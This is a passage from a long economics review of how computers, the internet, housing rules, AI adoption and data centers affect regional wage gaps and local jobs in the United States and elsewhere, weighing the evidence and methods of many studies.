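Prosperous counties might have bought more technology and also raised wages for some other reason. The economists tried to rule this out by predicting each county's internet use partly from differences in the cost of communications technology, which should not affect wages in any other way. They also found that in the 163 counties, the link between the internet and wage growth appears only from 1996, once businesses had begun to connect. These checks make a causal effect plausible, but the period ends at the height of the dot-com boom, when investors were putting a lot of money into many of the same places. Five years is also too short a time to show whether poorer counties benefited later.

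Forman and colleagues found that educated counties gained little unless they were also large, rich and full of firms that already used computers. They point out that subsidies for internet infrastructure usually included little or nothing for training people to use it.

### Which jobs appeared and which disappeared

Computers created new kinds of work. Berger and Frey (2016), in *Did the Computer Revolution shift the fortunes of U.S. cities?*, traced where this work appeared using the titles the US Census Bureau added when it updated its list of occupations. In the 1970s, new titles were mostly in occupations that relied on routine skills. After 1980, they were mainly in work that required abstract skills, such as analysis and dealing with people. Nextgov's *How the Computer Revolution Changed US Cities* (2016) gives examples from the lists of jobs with the most new titles. The early lists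 include welfare aides and construction laborers. By the 1990s, every occupation listed had some connection with computers, including radiation therapists, who depend on modern scanners.

The new jobs went disproportionately to cities whose residents already had analytical and interactive skills. In *Technology Shocks and Urban Evolutions*, an earlier version of the study, Berger and Frey found that cities that had historically specialized in cognitive work moved their workers into new occupations more readily. A city of machine operators had fewer people who could become database administrators than a city of analysts did.

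Office workers with routine tasks fared worse, especially in expensive cities. Jan Eeckhout, Christoph Hedtrich and Roberto Pinheiro studied ICT spending at more than 200,000 workplaces in 2015 and found that firms in expensive cities spend more on ICT per worker, according to the American Economic Association's *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (2026). They also found that jobs for bookkeepers, administrative assistants and data-entry clerks disappeared faster in those cities. In 1990 these jobs made up a larger share of employment in high-rent cities than elsewhere, but by 2015 they made up a smaller share.

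The three economists explain this by relative prices. Accounting software costs the same in New York as in Tulsa, but a New York bookkeeper needs a higher wage to pay the rent, so a New York employer saves more by buying the software. How much employers substitute ICT for labor depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in ICT used per worker when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to ICT. The estimated elasticity was 2.5 for routine office work and 0.87 for work such as science and engineering.

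Cheaper ICT replaces bookkeepers, for whom the elasticity is 2.5, and makes engineers, for whom it is 0.87, more useful. ICT prices fell 65% after 1990. If wages had stayed the same, these elasticities would imply about 14 times as much ICT per bookkeeper, and employers would spend nearly five times as much on ICT for each dollar of bookkeepers' wages. ICT per engineer would rise only about 2.5 times, and spending on it would fall slightly relative to engineers' pay.

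In a model by Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro, holding ICT prices at their 1990 level shrinks the gap between expensive and cheap cities in the loss of routine office jobs by about 30%. Most of the gap therefore has other causes. Rich cities may also have lost clerical jobs because companies moved back offices to cheaper places, as they moved customer support out of the tech hubs.

### How long the skilled jobs stay put

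A region that misses the start of a technology might still gain jobs from it later. *The diffusion of disruptive technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021) tested this by following 29 technologies. The final version, *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,286, from the barcode reader to machine learning.

The economists searched about three million patents for two-word phrases that were new since 1970 and that other inventors had cited heavily. They used Wikipedia to remove phrases that did not describe a technology. They called the places that produced most of a technology's early patents its "pioneer locations". They then found 51 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of the technologies.

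Silicon Valley and the corridor from Boston to Washington account for 56% of the pioneer locations of the 276 technologies that company executives and investors discussed most. At first, a technology's job advertisements are about twice as common in its pioneer locations as the size of the local job market would predict. This lead shrinks each year by about 3% of its original size, and at that rate it would disappear after 34 years.

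Skilled jobs spread more slowly than low-skilled ones. Kalyani and colleagues estimate that a pioneer's advantage lasts 45 years in occupations where most workers have degrees, and 31 years in those where few do. The jobs would take more than 50 years to spread evenly over the country. Research, development and production tend to stay near the place of invention, while work that only uses the technology spreads. For example, a company might design tablet software in San Jose for decades, but within a few years cinemas everywhere hire people to sell tickets on a tablet.

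These durations are linear extrapolations, since few of the technologies were much older than 30 years. Job advertisements also stop mentioning a technology once employers assume everyone knows it, which could hide its use in ordinary jobs and places and make its spread look slower than it was. Advertisements cover only openings, so they leave out jobs that disappeared, such as those of bookkeepers.

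Early leadership does not guarantee prosperity, either. Rochester was one of four pioneer locations for digital imaging, the technology that later ruined Kodak.

### The housing explanation

Ganong and Shoag have a different explanation for the end of convergence, which starts with migration. For most of the 20th century, people moved from poor states to rich ones, which narrowed the income gap in two ways. The newcomers competed for jobs and held down wages in the rich states, while workers who stayed behind faced less competition. The migrants were also less skilled on average than the people they joined, which lowered average income in the rich states. If a rich state has 100 workers who earn $60,000 each, and 20 people arrive who earn $30,000 each, the state's average falls to $55,000 even though nobody has taken a pay cut.

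Moving to a rich state then became a bad deal for low-paid workers. Ganong and Shoag compare lawyers and janitors in the New York area with those in the Deep South:

| Pay in the New York area compared with the Deep South | 1960 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, before housing costs | 38% higher | 46% higher |
| Lawyers, after housing costs | 39% higher | 39% higher |
| Janitors, before housing costs | 84% higher | 28% higher |
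| Janitors, after housing costs | 70% higher | 7% lower |

By 2010 housing took 52% of a New York janitor's income and 21% of a lawyer's. More widely, census data show that both skilled and unskilled workers were moving toward high-income areas in the late 1930s. In the late 1990s skilled workers still were, but unskilled workers were, on balance, moving away.

Ganong and Shoag's explanation is restrictions on building. If a rich state allows new homes, migrants arrive and prices stay moderate. If it doesn't, high incomes push up house prices, and only people with high pay can afford to come. To measure restrictions, Ganong and Shoag counted how often each state's appeals courts mentioned "land use", relative to population, because they expected controversial building rules to end up in court. The national count was about a quarter of its later level in 1970 and about three quarters by 1990.

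They scored each state in each year from 0 (least regulated) to 1 (most regulated). At a score of 0, a 1% lead in income was associated with about 0.02 percentage points less growth a year, which is strong convergence. At a score of 1, this difference in growth was only about a third as large. From 1990 to 2010, incomes still converged among states with few land-use cases, but not among states with many.

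Reverse causation is possible, because residents of states that stay rich may be able to afford to fight developers. Ganong and Shoag therefore counted each state's land-use cases from before 1965, long before convergence slowed. States with many such cases converged as fast as the others until the 1980s and more slowly afterward. The same change occurred in counties where water or steep slopes leave little land to build on. The total number of appeals court cases does not predict the slowdown.

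### How much each account explains

The studies give shares, but they are shares of different things:

| Study | Change to be explained | Proposed cause | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckert and colleagues | Wider wage gap between dense and sparse zones since 1980 | Cheaper ICT | About 75% |
| Forman and colleagues | Faster wage growth in 163 rich counties, 1995 to 2000 | Advanced business internet | Over half |
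| Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro | Faster loss of routine office jobs in expensive cities since 1990 | Cheaper ICT | About 30% |
| Ganong and Shoag | Slower convergence between states | Land-use rules | About 45%, as a rough calculation |

The last figure follows from Ganong and Shoag's estimates. The average regulation score rose from 0.15 in 1950 to 0.64 in 1990, and each full point reduces the strength of convergence by 1.3. The strength of convergence fell from 2.41 to 0.99 between the two periods, so regulation would explain about 0.64 of the 1.42 drop. This assumes the link they found between regulation and convergence is entirely causal.

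Eckert and colleagues stress that the end of wage convergence and the wage gap between dense and sparse places are separate facts, since some sparse areas have high wages and some dense ones low wages. So the 75% figure for ICT does not apply to the end of convergence. When the researchers ranked zones by initial wage, they found about the same wage growth in every group. Poorer zones stopped catching up, but on average they did not fall further behind. Computers greatly increased the wage advantage of dense places, which helps to explain why rich cities with large service firms pulled away, but this explains less about a poor region that is neither dense nor sparse.

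Evidence on which workers' wages stopped converging favors technology over housing as the explanation. Conversable Economist's *Why Has US Regional Convergence Declined* (2018) discusses the housing study alongside Giannone's, which found that convergence ended only for college-educated workers. If expensive housing kept low-paid workers out of rich cities, their wages are the ones that should have stopped converging. Housing could still have affected convergence in states' average incomes, because migration can change a state's average without changing anyone's wage.

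Low-paid workers may also have left rich cities for lack of good jobs. Autor (2020), in *The Faltering Escalator of Urban Opportunity*, argues that city workers without degrees lost middle-paid factory and office jobs and ended up in cleaning, security and food service. The fall in janitors' pay advantage in New York, from 84% to 28% before rent, is consistent with this. Part of that drop comes from the convergence that took place until 1980, so technology can't explain all of it.

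The link between building rules and house prices is disputed. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, found that from 2000 to 2020 a given rise in a city's income was associated with the same growth in house prices, housing and population, regardless of how constrained its housing supply was thought to be. If restrictions mattered as much as Ganong and Shoag believe, constrained cities should have had faster price growth and slower population growth. In a later version of the paper, Louie and colleagues suggest that richer residents also pay for better homes, which raises prices without a shortage of land.

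The economist Furth objected that a city's total income depends partly on how much housing it builds, because a city that lets more people in has more earners. Comparing cities with equal income growth would then hide the effect of building restrictions. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) reject this objection in *Response to Furth (2025)*. The dispute is unresolved, but it affects only the part of the housing account that blames those restrictions for high rents. High rent can deter a janitor from moving to a city whether it comes from zoning or from well-paid bankers and programmers bidding it up.

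The two accounts overlap. If cheaper ICT raises pay at large service firms in New York, their staff can pay more for apartments. Higher rents then raise the wage that a bookkeeper needs, which gives her employer another reason to replace her with software, so she loses her job and her affordable apartment at about the same time. A newer model in *Urban-Biased Structural Change* (Wong, Novy and colleagues, 2026) complicates this sequence. They argue that the growing variety of restaurants and other local services makes big cities pleasant enough that workers accept smaller raises, which holds down labor costs for large service firms and helps them grow. On that view, wage figures understate how much better off people in big cities have become.

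A poorer region's options depend on which account is closer to the truth. If housing is the main cause, its low-paid workers lost the chance to move somewhere better, and Alabama's state government cannot change zoning in New Jersey. If ICT is the main cause, the region lacks large service employers. It can try to attract them, but cheaper technology has so far made dense cities more attractive to such firms, and Forman and colleagues found that internet connections alone did not raise wages in places without these employers.

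## Where AI is used and which regions' jobs it affects

In the late 1990s, firms needed skilled staff to install advanced internet systems, and wages rose mainly in counties that already had such workers. Starting to use AI takes much less technical skill. A law office in Toledo needs a subscription and a web browser, and it gets the same model at the same price as a firm in Manhattan.

Equal access to AI could narrow the gaps between regions, especially if AI helps inexperienced workers most. Suppose a senior lawyer drafts ten contracts a week and a newcomer drafts five. If AI lets the senior draft eleven and the newcomer eight, the senior's lead falls from 100% to about 38%. A town that has trouble attracting senior lawyers would then be at less of a disadvantage.

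AI could also widen the gaps, because other ways of using it cost more than a chatbot. A bank that wants AI to answer its customers has to connect the model to its own records, check the answers and train its staff, and much of that cost is the same for a thousand customers as for a million. In *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, the International Monetary Fund economist Huang (2025) models a firm that pays a fixed cost to adopt AI and then produces more cheaply. The baseline assumes that AI saves 27% of the cost of the work it is used for. At that rate, a system that costs $50,000 a year saves money only for a firm that spends more than about $185,000 a year on that work, while a $2,400 subscription does so for any firm that spends more than about $8,900. Cheap subscriptions therefore help make regions more equal, while custom systems mainly benefit places with large firms.

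Practice may matter too. In the March 2026 Economic Index, a study of how people use Anthropic's Claude models (Anthropic, 2026), people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, or 3 points more often on the same narrowly defined task. The true effect of practice may be smaller, because Claude itself rated whether conversations succeeded, and people who had found Claude useless had already left. Regions that adopted early may have a head start, but newcomers could probably make up a few points within months.

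### Use by state, metro area and county

The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% said yes, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share rose from 17.7% in January to 21.7% in July, according to an analysis by the office-space company WeWork that appears in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

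The figure for late 2025 was only about 10%, but most of the increase comes from a change in the survey's wording. The survey used to ask about AI in producing goods or services, and since November 2025 it has asked about AI in any business function (Garcia Luna, 2026, *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*).

The District of Columbia, Arizona and Colorado had the highest shares of businesses reporting AI use in the first half of 2026 (O'Bannon 2026, *Washington, D.C., Arizona, and Colorado Lead in Reported Business AI Use*). Many other states are close to the national average. Garcia Luna puts the average for Minnesota, Montana and the Dakotas at about 18%, with Minnesota at 20%. Poleg, in *Business AI use by state*, cautions that sampling error limits precise comparisons between states. Because the gaps are small and the survey question changed a year ago, the survey is a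 poor guide to whether states are converging.

Firm size and industry make more difference. Garcia Luna reports that 30% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 17% of firms with fewer than 20. Nearly 40% of firms in information and professional services use it, compared with about 12% in manufacturing and less than 10% in farming, transportation, restaurants and construction. Firms that don't plan to use AI most often say that it doesn't apply to their work. This may well be true of a roofing company, for example, and a cheaper subscription would not lead such a firm to adopt AI.

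*Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, estimates AI use among people rather than firms, down to the county level. The researchers start with anonymous records of which Microsoft users, mostly on desktops and laptops, open AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They adjust for access to phones, computers and broadband, then scale the results to match a national estimate. The state and metro figures in this table come from two articles on the Microsoft data, Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) and Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026).

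| Place | Share of working-age people who use AI |
|---|---|
| United States | 31.3% |
| Counties in metro areas | 32.9% |
| Other counties with 5,000 to 49,999 urban residents | 21.8% |
| Rural counties | 16.2% |
| Maryland, the highest state | 36.3% |
| Washington, highest of the 35 largest metro areas | almost 40% |
| Pittsburgh, lowest of the 35 | just over 25% |
| Williamsburg, Virginia, the highest county-level area | nearly 75% |

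The gap between city and countryside is much wider than the gap between most states. Williamsburg and the other places near the top are college towns. In 13 of the 15 leading counties with at least 10,000 working-age residents, the share of people aged 18 to 24 is among the top 5% in the country. Misra and colleagues also found more AI use in counties with more jobs in professional services, information, finance and health care, and less in counties that depend on manufacturing, farming, construction or mining. This held after they accounted for age, income and urban character. Axios reports that more than half of city residents think AI is likely to act in the public interest, compared with less than 40% of rural residents.

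AI use is hard to measure in individual rural counties. Harding County, New Mexico, has 635 people, too few for its own records to give a reliable rate, so Misra and colleagues' statistical model estimates the rate almost entirely from neighboring counties, residents' ages and how rural the county is. A small county where unusually many people used AI would look ordinary in these data. The researchers tested their method by removing each state in turn and predicting its counties from the rest, and the predictions differed from the full estimates by 2 percentage points on average. This test measures the method's consistency, but nobody has an independent count of AI users by county to check its accuracy. Errors of that size are too small to explain the 16.7-point gap between metro and rural counties, although the gap could still be off if Microsoft's rural customers differ from other rural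 people.

### Whether the gaps are closing

The county estimates cover only one point in time, so the best evidence of change comes from data on Claude use. Anthropic divides each state's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. In the September 2025 data, this ratio was highest in Washington, DC, at 3.82, and lowest in Mississippi, according to Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven*.

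Between August 2025 and February 2026, the top five states' share of per-person Claude use fell from 30% to 24%. If use were equal across the states and Washington, D.C., any five would have about 10%, so the top five's excess over an equal share shrank by about 30% in six months. The pace then slowed. Anthropic had earlier projected that states would reach roughly equal use in two to five years, but after adding the February data it projected five to nine.

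Some of this narrowing probably comes from casual users. Across all countries, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total between November and February, with more questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance. States can converge in conversations per person while still differing in how much of that use earns money.

ChatGPT has many more users than Claude, but its public data are less useful for studying business use because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes accounts that companies manage. Washington also had the most ChatGPT messages per person, according to Sherwood News' *The way different states use ChatGPT could tell us a lot*, which covers data to the end of 2025. So Washington leads on business use, on Microsoft's ranking of large metro areas and on both chatbots, although its metro area attracts little venture capital. Its government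 agencies, law firms and consultancies employ people who write for a living.

The gap between countries, however, is widening. The 20 countries with the most Claude use per person accounted for 45% of population-adjusted use in November 2025 and 48% in February 2026. The United States ranks 21st in the share of people who use AI, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026), even though it has most of the leading AI firms.

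### How economists calculate exposure

Use figures show who has started. To estimate whose work AI could change, economists calculate "exposure", the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. They begin with a list of tasks for each occupation, usually from O*NET, a US government database. People or language models then score each task. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, with more weight on important tasks:

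occupation's exposure = sum over its tasks of (task's weight × task's score)

region's exposure = sum over occupations of (share of local workers × occupation's exposure)

With invented scores for four groups of workers, the calculation for two places looks like this:

| Group | AI score | Robot score | Workers in an office city | Workers in a factory town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, lawyers and programmers | 0.6 | 0 | 40% | 10% |
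| Clerks | 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 15% |
| Shop and care workers | 0.2 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| Machine operators | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10% | 45% |
| **Exposure to AI** | | | **0.41** | **0.24** |
| **Exposure to robots** | | | **0.06** | **0.27** |

The office city is more exposed to AI and the factory town to robots only because of the jobs their residents have. Real estimates show the same pattern. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that about 32% of urban workers and 21% of rural workers in rich countries are exposed to generative AI. The OECD's announcement, published by DevelopmentAid, says earlier automation mostly affected manufacturing regions and places outside big cities.

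Orrell (2025), in *AI and American Dynamism*, recalls that a 2019 Brookings study used trends from 1980 to 2016 to predict AI's effects on 800 occupations and concluded that routine work was most at risk. Chatbots then turned out to be good at writing, analysis and code, the work that had enriched cities with many office jobs.

Some studies add guesses about how fast each place will adopt AI. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) uses O*NET tasks to compare five American metro areas, but it also assumes that adoption will level off at 92% in the Bay Area and 78% in New York, so any ranking of the two reflects that assumption as well as their jobs.

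Exposure to AI can raise or lower the number of jobs in a region. If AI lets each of a city's 100 accountants do 25% more work, and cheaper accounting leads clients to buy 10% more of it, the city needs only 88 accountants. If clients buy 50% more, it needs 120. Exposure is the same in both cases, and the task scores don't measure how clients will respond.

Workers are also divided about how AI will affect their jobs. In the June 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to their activity. Early-career workers thought AI could do a larger share of their work than other groups did, and they worried most about losing their jobs. But the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The respondents were Claude users who chose to take part, and a far larger share of them were programmers than in the general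 workforce.

### What has happened to wages and jobs

The most detailed estimates for local labor markets in the United States predate chatbots. Huang studied 722 commuting zones from 2010 to 2021, when business AI meant tools such as machine vision, voice recognition and self-driving warehouse carts. Huang estimated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries and the share of firms in each industry that had adopted these tools. Booming areas may adopt more AI and hire more people, which would hide any harm. Huang therefore predicted each zone's exposure from its industries in 1990 and from adoption in the European Union, neither of which should depend on a recent local boom.

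Zones that were one standard deviation more exposed to AI (a typical difference between zones) ended up with an employment rate about 1 percentage point lower and average wages 2.3% lower than otherwise similar zones. Manufacturing, low-skill services and middle-skill workers had most of the losses, much as they did with robots and Chinese imports. Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2025), who measured exposure by the growth of AI-related professions, also found that more exposed zones did worse.

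These estimates compare zones with one another. If AI makes the whole country richer, every zone may gain, with the exposed ones gaining less, but the method would still show a loss. When Huang put the estimates into a model of the national economy with 27% cost savings, one more adopting firm in every thousand raised national employment and wages. With much smaller savings, both fell.

The most direct evidence on generative AI comes from Beijing. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) matched nearly five million online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 to standard occupations and used five language models to score the exposure of their tasks. Exposure was highest in the university and technology district of Zhongguancun, the financial district and the main business district.

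He and colleagues then compared advertised wages before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 across neighborhoods with different levels of exposure in 2018. This difference-in-differences design uses the change in less exposed neighborhoods to estimate what would have happened in more exposed ones without AI. Advertised wages fell by about 13% in neighborhoods one standard deviation more exposed, relative to the others. The relative decline was about 17.5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, though the 2024 estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The more exposed neighborhoods kept attracting highly educated workers despite the decline, which He and colleagues call a "high-skill trap". They suggest that AI made skilled tasks easier just as more graduates were competing for them.

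The 13% estimate is probably too high. Wages in the most exposed neighborhoods peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when the Chinese government was tightening control of its technology companies. The estimate barely moves when He and colleagues control for that campaign, the pandemic and the property slump. But they have only two earlier years to compare with 2022, and a second method they tried failed its test for similar trends beforehand. OpenAI also does not offer ChatGPT in China, and the main domestic chatbots opened to the public only in the second half of 2023, so a 17.5% fall in that year's wages would be a remarkably fast response.

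If the direction is right, AI slightly narrowed the wage gap within Beijing by lowering pay at the top. Wages in the least exposed neighborhoods, on the outskirts, held fairly steady.

Tran and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about cities. In their results, greater exposure to automation is associated with lower employment, especially in rural regions, while each standard deviation of AI exposure is associated with 2.6% to 2.8% higher wages. However, they describe their 120 regions as an "illustrative calibration" and never name a country, so their coefficients are not evidence about any real place. Their paper is still a useful template for separating the effects of robots from those of AI.

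In the Census Bureau's spring 2026 supplement, about 96% of firms that used AI said it had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and the rest were split evenly between increases and decreases, according to Garcia Luna. One in ten said AI was doing tasks that employees used to do.

### A model of AI and city size

Kikuchi (2025), in *AI-Driven Spatial Distribution Dynamics*, adds AI to a standard theory of why cities grow. In the theory, workers move to wherever their pay goes furthest. Kikuchi multiplies each place's wage by a factor for AI:

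value of living in a place = wage × Φ ÷ local cost of living

Φ = 1 + a × A + b × N + c × S + d × (A × N × S)

A is how much AI the place uses, N is how well connected it is to other AI-using places, and S is the knowledge it picks up from them. The positive constants a, b, c and d set how much each part matters.

The last term drives the concentration because it multiplies the three advantages together. If all four constants are 0.1, Φ is 2.4 in a leading city that scores 2 on A, N and S, and 1.4 in a town that scores 1 on each, a lead of 71%. Without the last term, Φ would be 1.6 and 1.3, a lead of 23%. Workers move to the city until higher rents cancel its advantage, which grows as they arrive.

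A second equation pulls the other way. How much knowledge passes between two places depends on physical distance and on the quality of the digital link:

strength of the link = α × distance^(−φ) + (1 − α) × digital quality^ψ

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the exponents φ and ψ are positive. If both exponents and the digital quality equal 1, a place ten times as far away gets 28% as much knowledge when α is 0.8 and 82% when α is 0.2. If AI lets people learn from colleagues they never meet, α falls and small towns lose less by being remote.

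The model can therefore produce either outcome, depending on its constants. Kikuchi estimates that AI raised concentration in Tokyo by 4.2 to 5.2 percentage points, using data on the city's 23 central wards from 2000 to 2023. One of the variables used to isolate AI's effect is the distance to large technology firms' head offices, which could easily affect where jobs go even without AI. The data also compare districts within one city, so they provide little evidence on whether Tokyo is pulling away from smaller Japanese cities.

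Kikuchi assumes that AI and skilled workers complement each other, so AI is worth most where graduates already live. The Beijing wages suggest that AI can also substitute for some of their skills. In that case, a big city's graduates would be less of an advantage, and the pull toward the city would weaken.

### Which mechanism the data favor

AI use is mildly concentrated in the data so far. Metro residents are twice as likely to use AI as rural residents. The Bay Area's share of AI job postings, by contrast, was more than six times its share of the population. Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta rank high in Microsoft's estimates of AI use, though they are not traditional technology hubs. Cheap access has clearly spread AI use beyond the places that make AI to wherever people do office work, but not yet much further.

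It is less clear whether heavier use makes a region richer. Oxford Economics' *AI will deepen regional inequality* (2026) forecasts that large cities with strong professional services will gain most, while industrial and rural areas struggle. Fortune (2026) suggests that the urban-rural divide may be widening faster, if adoption speeds up productivity and wage growth. That condition may not hold. In Huang's data and in Beijing, the more exposed places did worse on wages, although one study predates chatbots and the other probably exaggerates their effect.

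Brookings argues that lagging regions should still worry, citing the estimate by Kalyani and colleagues that a new technology's jobs take decades to spread. That estimate covers jobs that build or work closely with a technology, while Anthropic's estimate of five to nine years covers people who use a chatbot. Both could be right, since Mississippi could use as much AI as Maryland by 2035 and still have few AI engineers.

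Cheaper cities that took in back-office work from expensive hubs may have the most to lose. According to Anthropic's March report, customer service is among the work that companies most often hand to Claude through automated systems. A call center in one of these cities can be highly exposed to AI while the company it serves has its head office elsewhere. If AI answers the calls, the city loses the wages, and the company and its customers get the savings, minus the fee for the model.

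## What a data center changes in the county that hosts it

A region that makes no AI models can still host the data centers that run them. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) reports that a hyperscale campus typically costs $500 million to $2 billion, draws 100 to 500 megawatts around the clock and needs 50 to 200 people to operate it. The host county gets about as much investment as a car plant would bring, but only about as many permanent jobs as a large supermarket.

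### Where the money goes

Most of the jobs come during construction. Meta's data center in Sarpy County, Nebraska, cost more than $2.5 billion and had over 1,300 construction workers at the peak. It now has over 300 permanent jobs, according to the magazine version of Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*. Google's $5.5 billion site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, employs 900 people, according to Axios' *Municipalities weigh economic benefits* (2025). Investment per permanent job is about $8 million in Sarpy County and $6 million in Council Bluffs.

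Much of the investment is spent outside the county. Alvarez and colleagues cite an industry estimate that electrical and mechanical systems make up 53% of construction costs, which don't include the servers. Factories elsewhere make most of this equipment. If a $1 billion campus employs 500 construction workers for two years at $80,000 a year each, their wages come to $80 million, or 8% of the cost, and some of those workers live in other counties.

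If the finished campus has 100 staff who earn $90,000 each, its payroll is $9 million a year. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a constant demand of 100 megawatts costs about $53 million a year, almost six times the payroll. That money goes to a utility whose power plants may be several counties away, and the profit from the computing goes to the owner. The county government may collect a lot of property tax, depending on the deal it made.

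Satellite images of night lights roughly show how far economic activity spreads. In Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*, Greg Wright describes a new data center as a bright dot that doesn't spread. He says the wider community around a large factory lights up over time. Intel's chip plants in Chandler, Arizona, employ nearly 10,000 people, and factories of that size attract suppliers and new residents.

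Industry forecasts usually predict many more jobs than the data center itself will employ, because they rely on input-output models. As *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains, these models start with direct jobs at the site, then add indirect jobs at its suppliers and induced jobs in the shops and restaurants where all these workers spend their pay. If a model assumes 0.6 supplier jobs for each job at the site, and 0.4 induced jobs for each site or supplier job, it predicts a total of 224 jobs from a staff of 100.

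The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, says the industry supported 4.7 million American jobs in 2023, according to Straight Arrow. *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, by the Ball State University economist Hicks, puts the number of people who work in data processing and hosting at just over 500,000, about a ninth of that figure.

Hicks objects that input-output models count gross jobs, when a county should care about net jobs. If a data center hires an electrician away from the local hospital and the hospital can't find a replacement, the models count one extra job even though the county has no more jobs than before.

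### Finding a fair comparison

Owners of hyperscale campuses choose sites mainly for power, land and fiber, and tax breaks matter little to them. Counties that have all three tend to be growing already. Bahar and Wright found that private employment in future host counties grew 13.6% between 2003 and 2007, before any of them had a large data center, compared with 7.8% in other counties.

A simple comparison of host counties with other counties credits data centers with growth that would have happened anyway. If host counties grow 3% a year with or without a data center and other counties grow 2%, the hosts will be about 5% ahead after five years. In their early draft, Bahar and Wright found a 15% gain in private employment using a simple comparison. When they instead compared each host with a weighted mix of counties that had previously grown at the same pace, the gain shrank to about 4%.

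A better comparison is between host counties and counties that grew as the hosts would have without a data center. Three studies published in 2026 each use a different set of comparison counties.

### Jobs and pay

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared changes in counties after their first data center opened with changes in similar counties that had none. Employment was about 0.9% higher over the first three years and 3.5% higher in the long run. In the long run, wages also rose 5%, the number of businesses 4.7% and household income 1.9%.

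Alvarez and colleagues point out that developers choose counties partly for their expected growth. Of two counties with similar past figures, the one with better prospects is more likely to get the data center. To avoid this problem, the economists use a shift-share instrument, which multiplies a fixed characteristic of each county (the share) by growth elsewhere (the shift). The shares are closeness to the fiber network and the urban college population in 1980, which both predict data center growth. The economists multiply the first by the growth of data center revenue in China and the second by its growth in countries other than the United States and China.

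A new hospital in an Ohio county does not affect data center growth in China. The county growth predicted from these products should therefore not reflect local causes, and the economists use only that predicted growth to estimate the effects from 1995 to 2020.

The main estimate for employment is an elasticity of 0.039, which means that a county with 1% more cumulative data center revenue than an otherwise similar county should have about 0.039% more jobs. A county with twice as much revenue should have about 2.7% more jobs.

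These results weaken when the economists add state fixed effects, which compare counties only with others in the same state. The employment estimate falls to 0.026 and is no longer statistically significant. The effect on electricity prices falls from 0.009 to 0.001, and the effect on construction jobs falls from 0.071 to 0.003. The gains in house prices and the number of businesses remain. States with many data centers, such as Texas, may have grown for other reasons, in which case the main estimate attributes some of that growth to data centers.

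The 1980 college population is also a questionable instrument. Large, educated counties gained from computers and the internet in many ways, as the wage studies of the 1990s found, and data centers were only one of them. When Alvarez and colleagues replace revenue with a yes-or-no measure of whether a county ever had a data center, the estimated gain in employment is about 19%, which seems far too large for buildings with so few staff. Bahar and Wright tried a similar instrument, using high-voltage substations, but it also predicted growth in finance and manufacturing, which data centers have no obvious way of helping. They kept it only as a rough check.

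In a newer version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced their instrument with one based on fiber network access points and terrain suited to long-distance cable routes. This instrument does not systematically predict how counties fared before the data center boom, which answers part of the objection. They still find gains in employment, payroll and the number of businesses.

In the May version, Alvarez and colleagues report that total wages on tax returns and the number of returns both rose 5.9% for each unit of log revenue, so the average wage per return did not change. With state fixed effects, wages rose 5.6% and returns rose 4.2%. Most of the extra wage income therefore came from more earners in the county.

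A third study, *New evidence on data center employment effects* (Bahar and Wright, 2026), compares labor markets near about 1,500 data centers with those near 52 projects that developers announced and then canceled. The canceled sites also had land, power and fiber that attracted developers, so they should resemble the places where developers did build.

Over the first decade after a labor market's first large data center opened, employment rose 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications. In a typical host county, that comes to roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change. These figures replace those in the study's May draft, which used about 770 facilities and implied about 4,400 extra private-sector jobs in the median host county. After such a large revision within a few months, the estimates could change again.

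Canceled projects are an imperfect comparison too. There are only 52, and developers cancel for reasons that may affect growth. If a utility could not supply enough power, other employers may have stayed away too, and the estimate would be too high. If wealthy residents blocked the project, their county may have prospered without it, and the estimate would be too low.

Hicks studied the 254 counties of Texas from 2000 to 2024, using the state's records of data centers that received tax incentives. He estimated that each opening added 153 jobs in data processing, close to Bahar and Wright's range, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. He found no net job gain across the whole information sector, which includes telecommunications and publishing. The clearest effect was a gain of about 195 commercial building jobs per opening. Host counties had already been growing at a different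 pace from other counties, so his main method could not estimate the effect on total employment. A second method showed no net growth. Hicks (2025) concluded in a column that data centers have "almost no local economic effects", with one possible exception.

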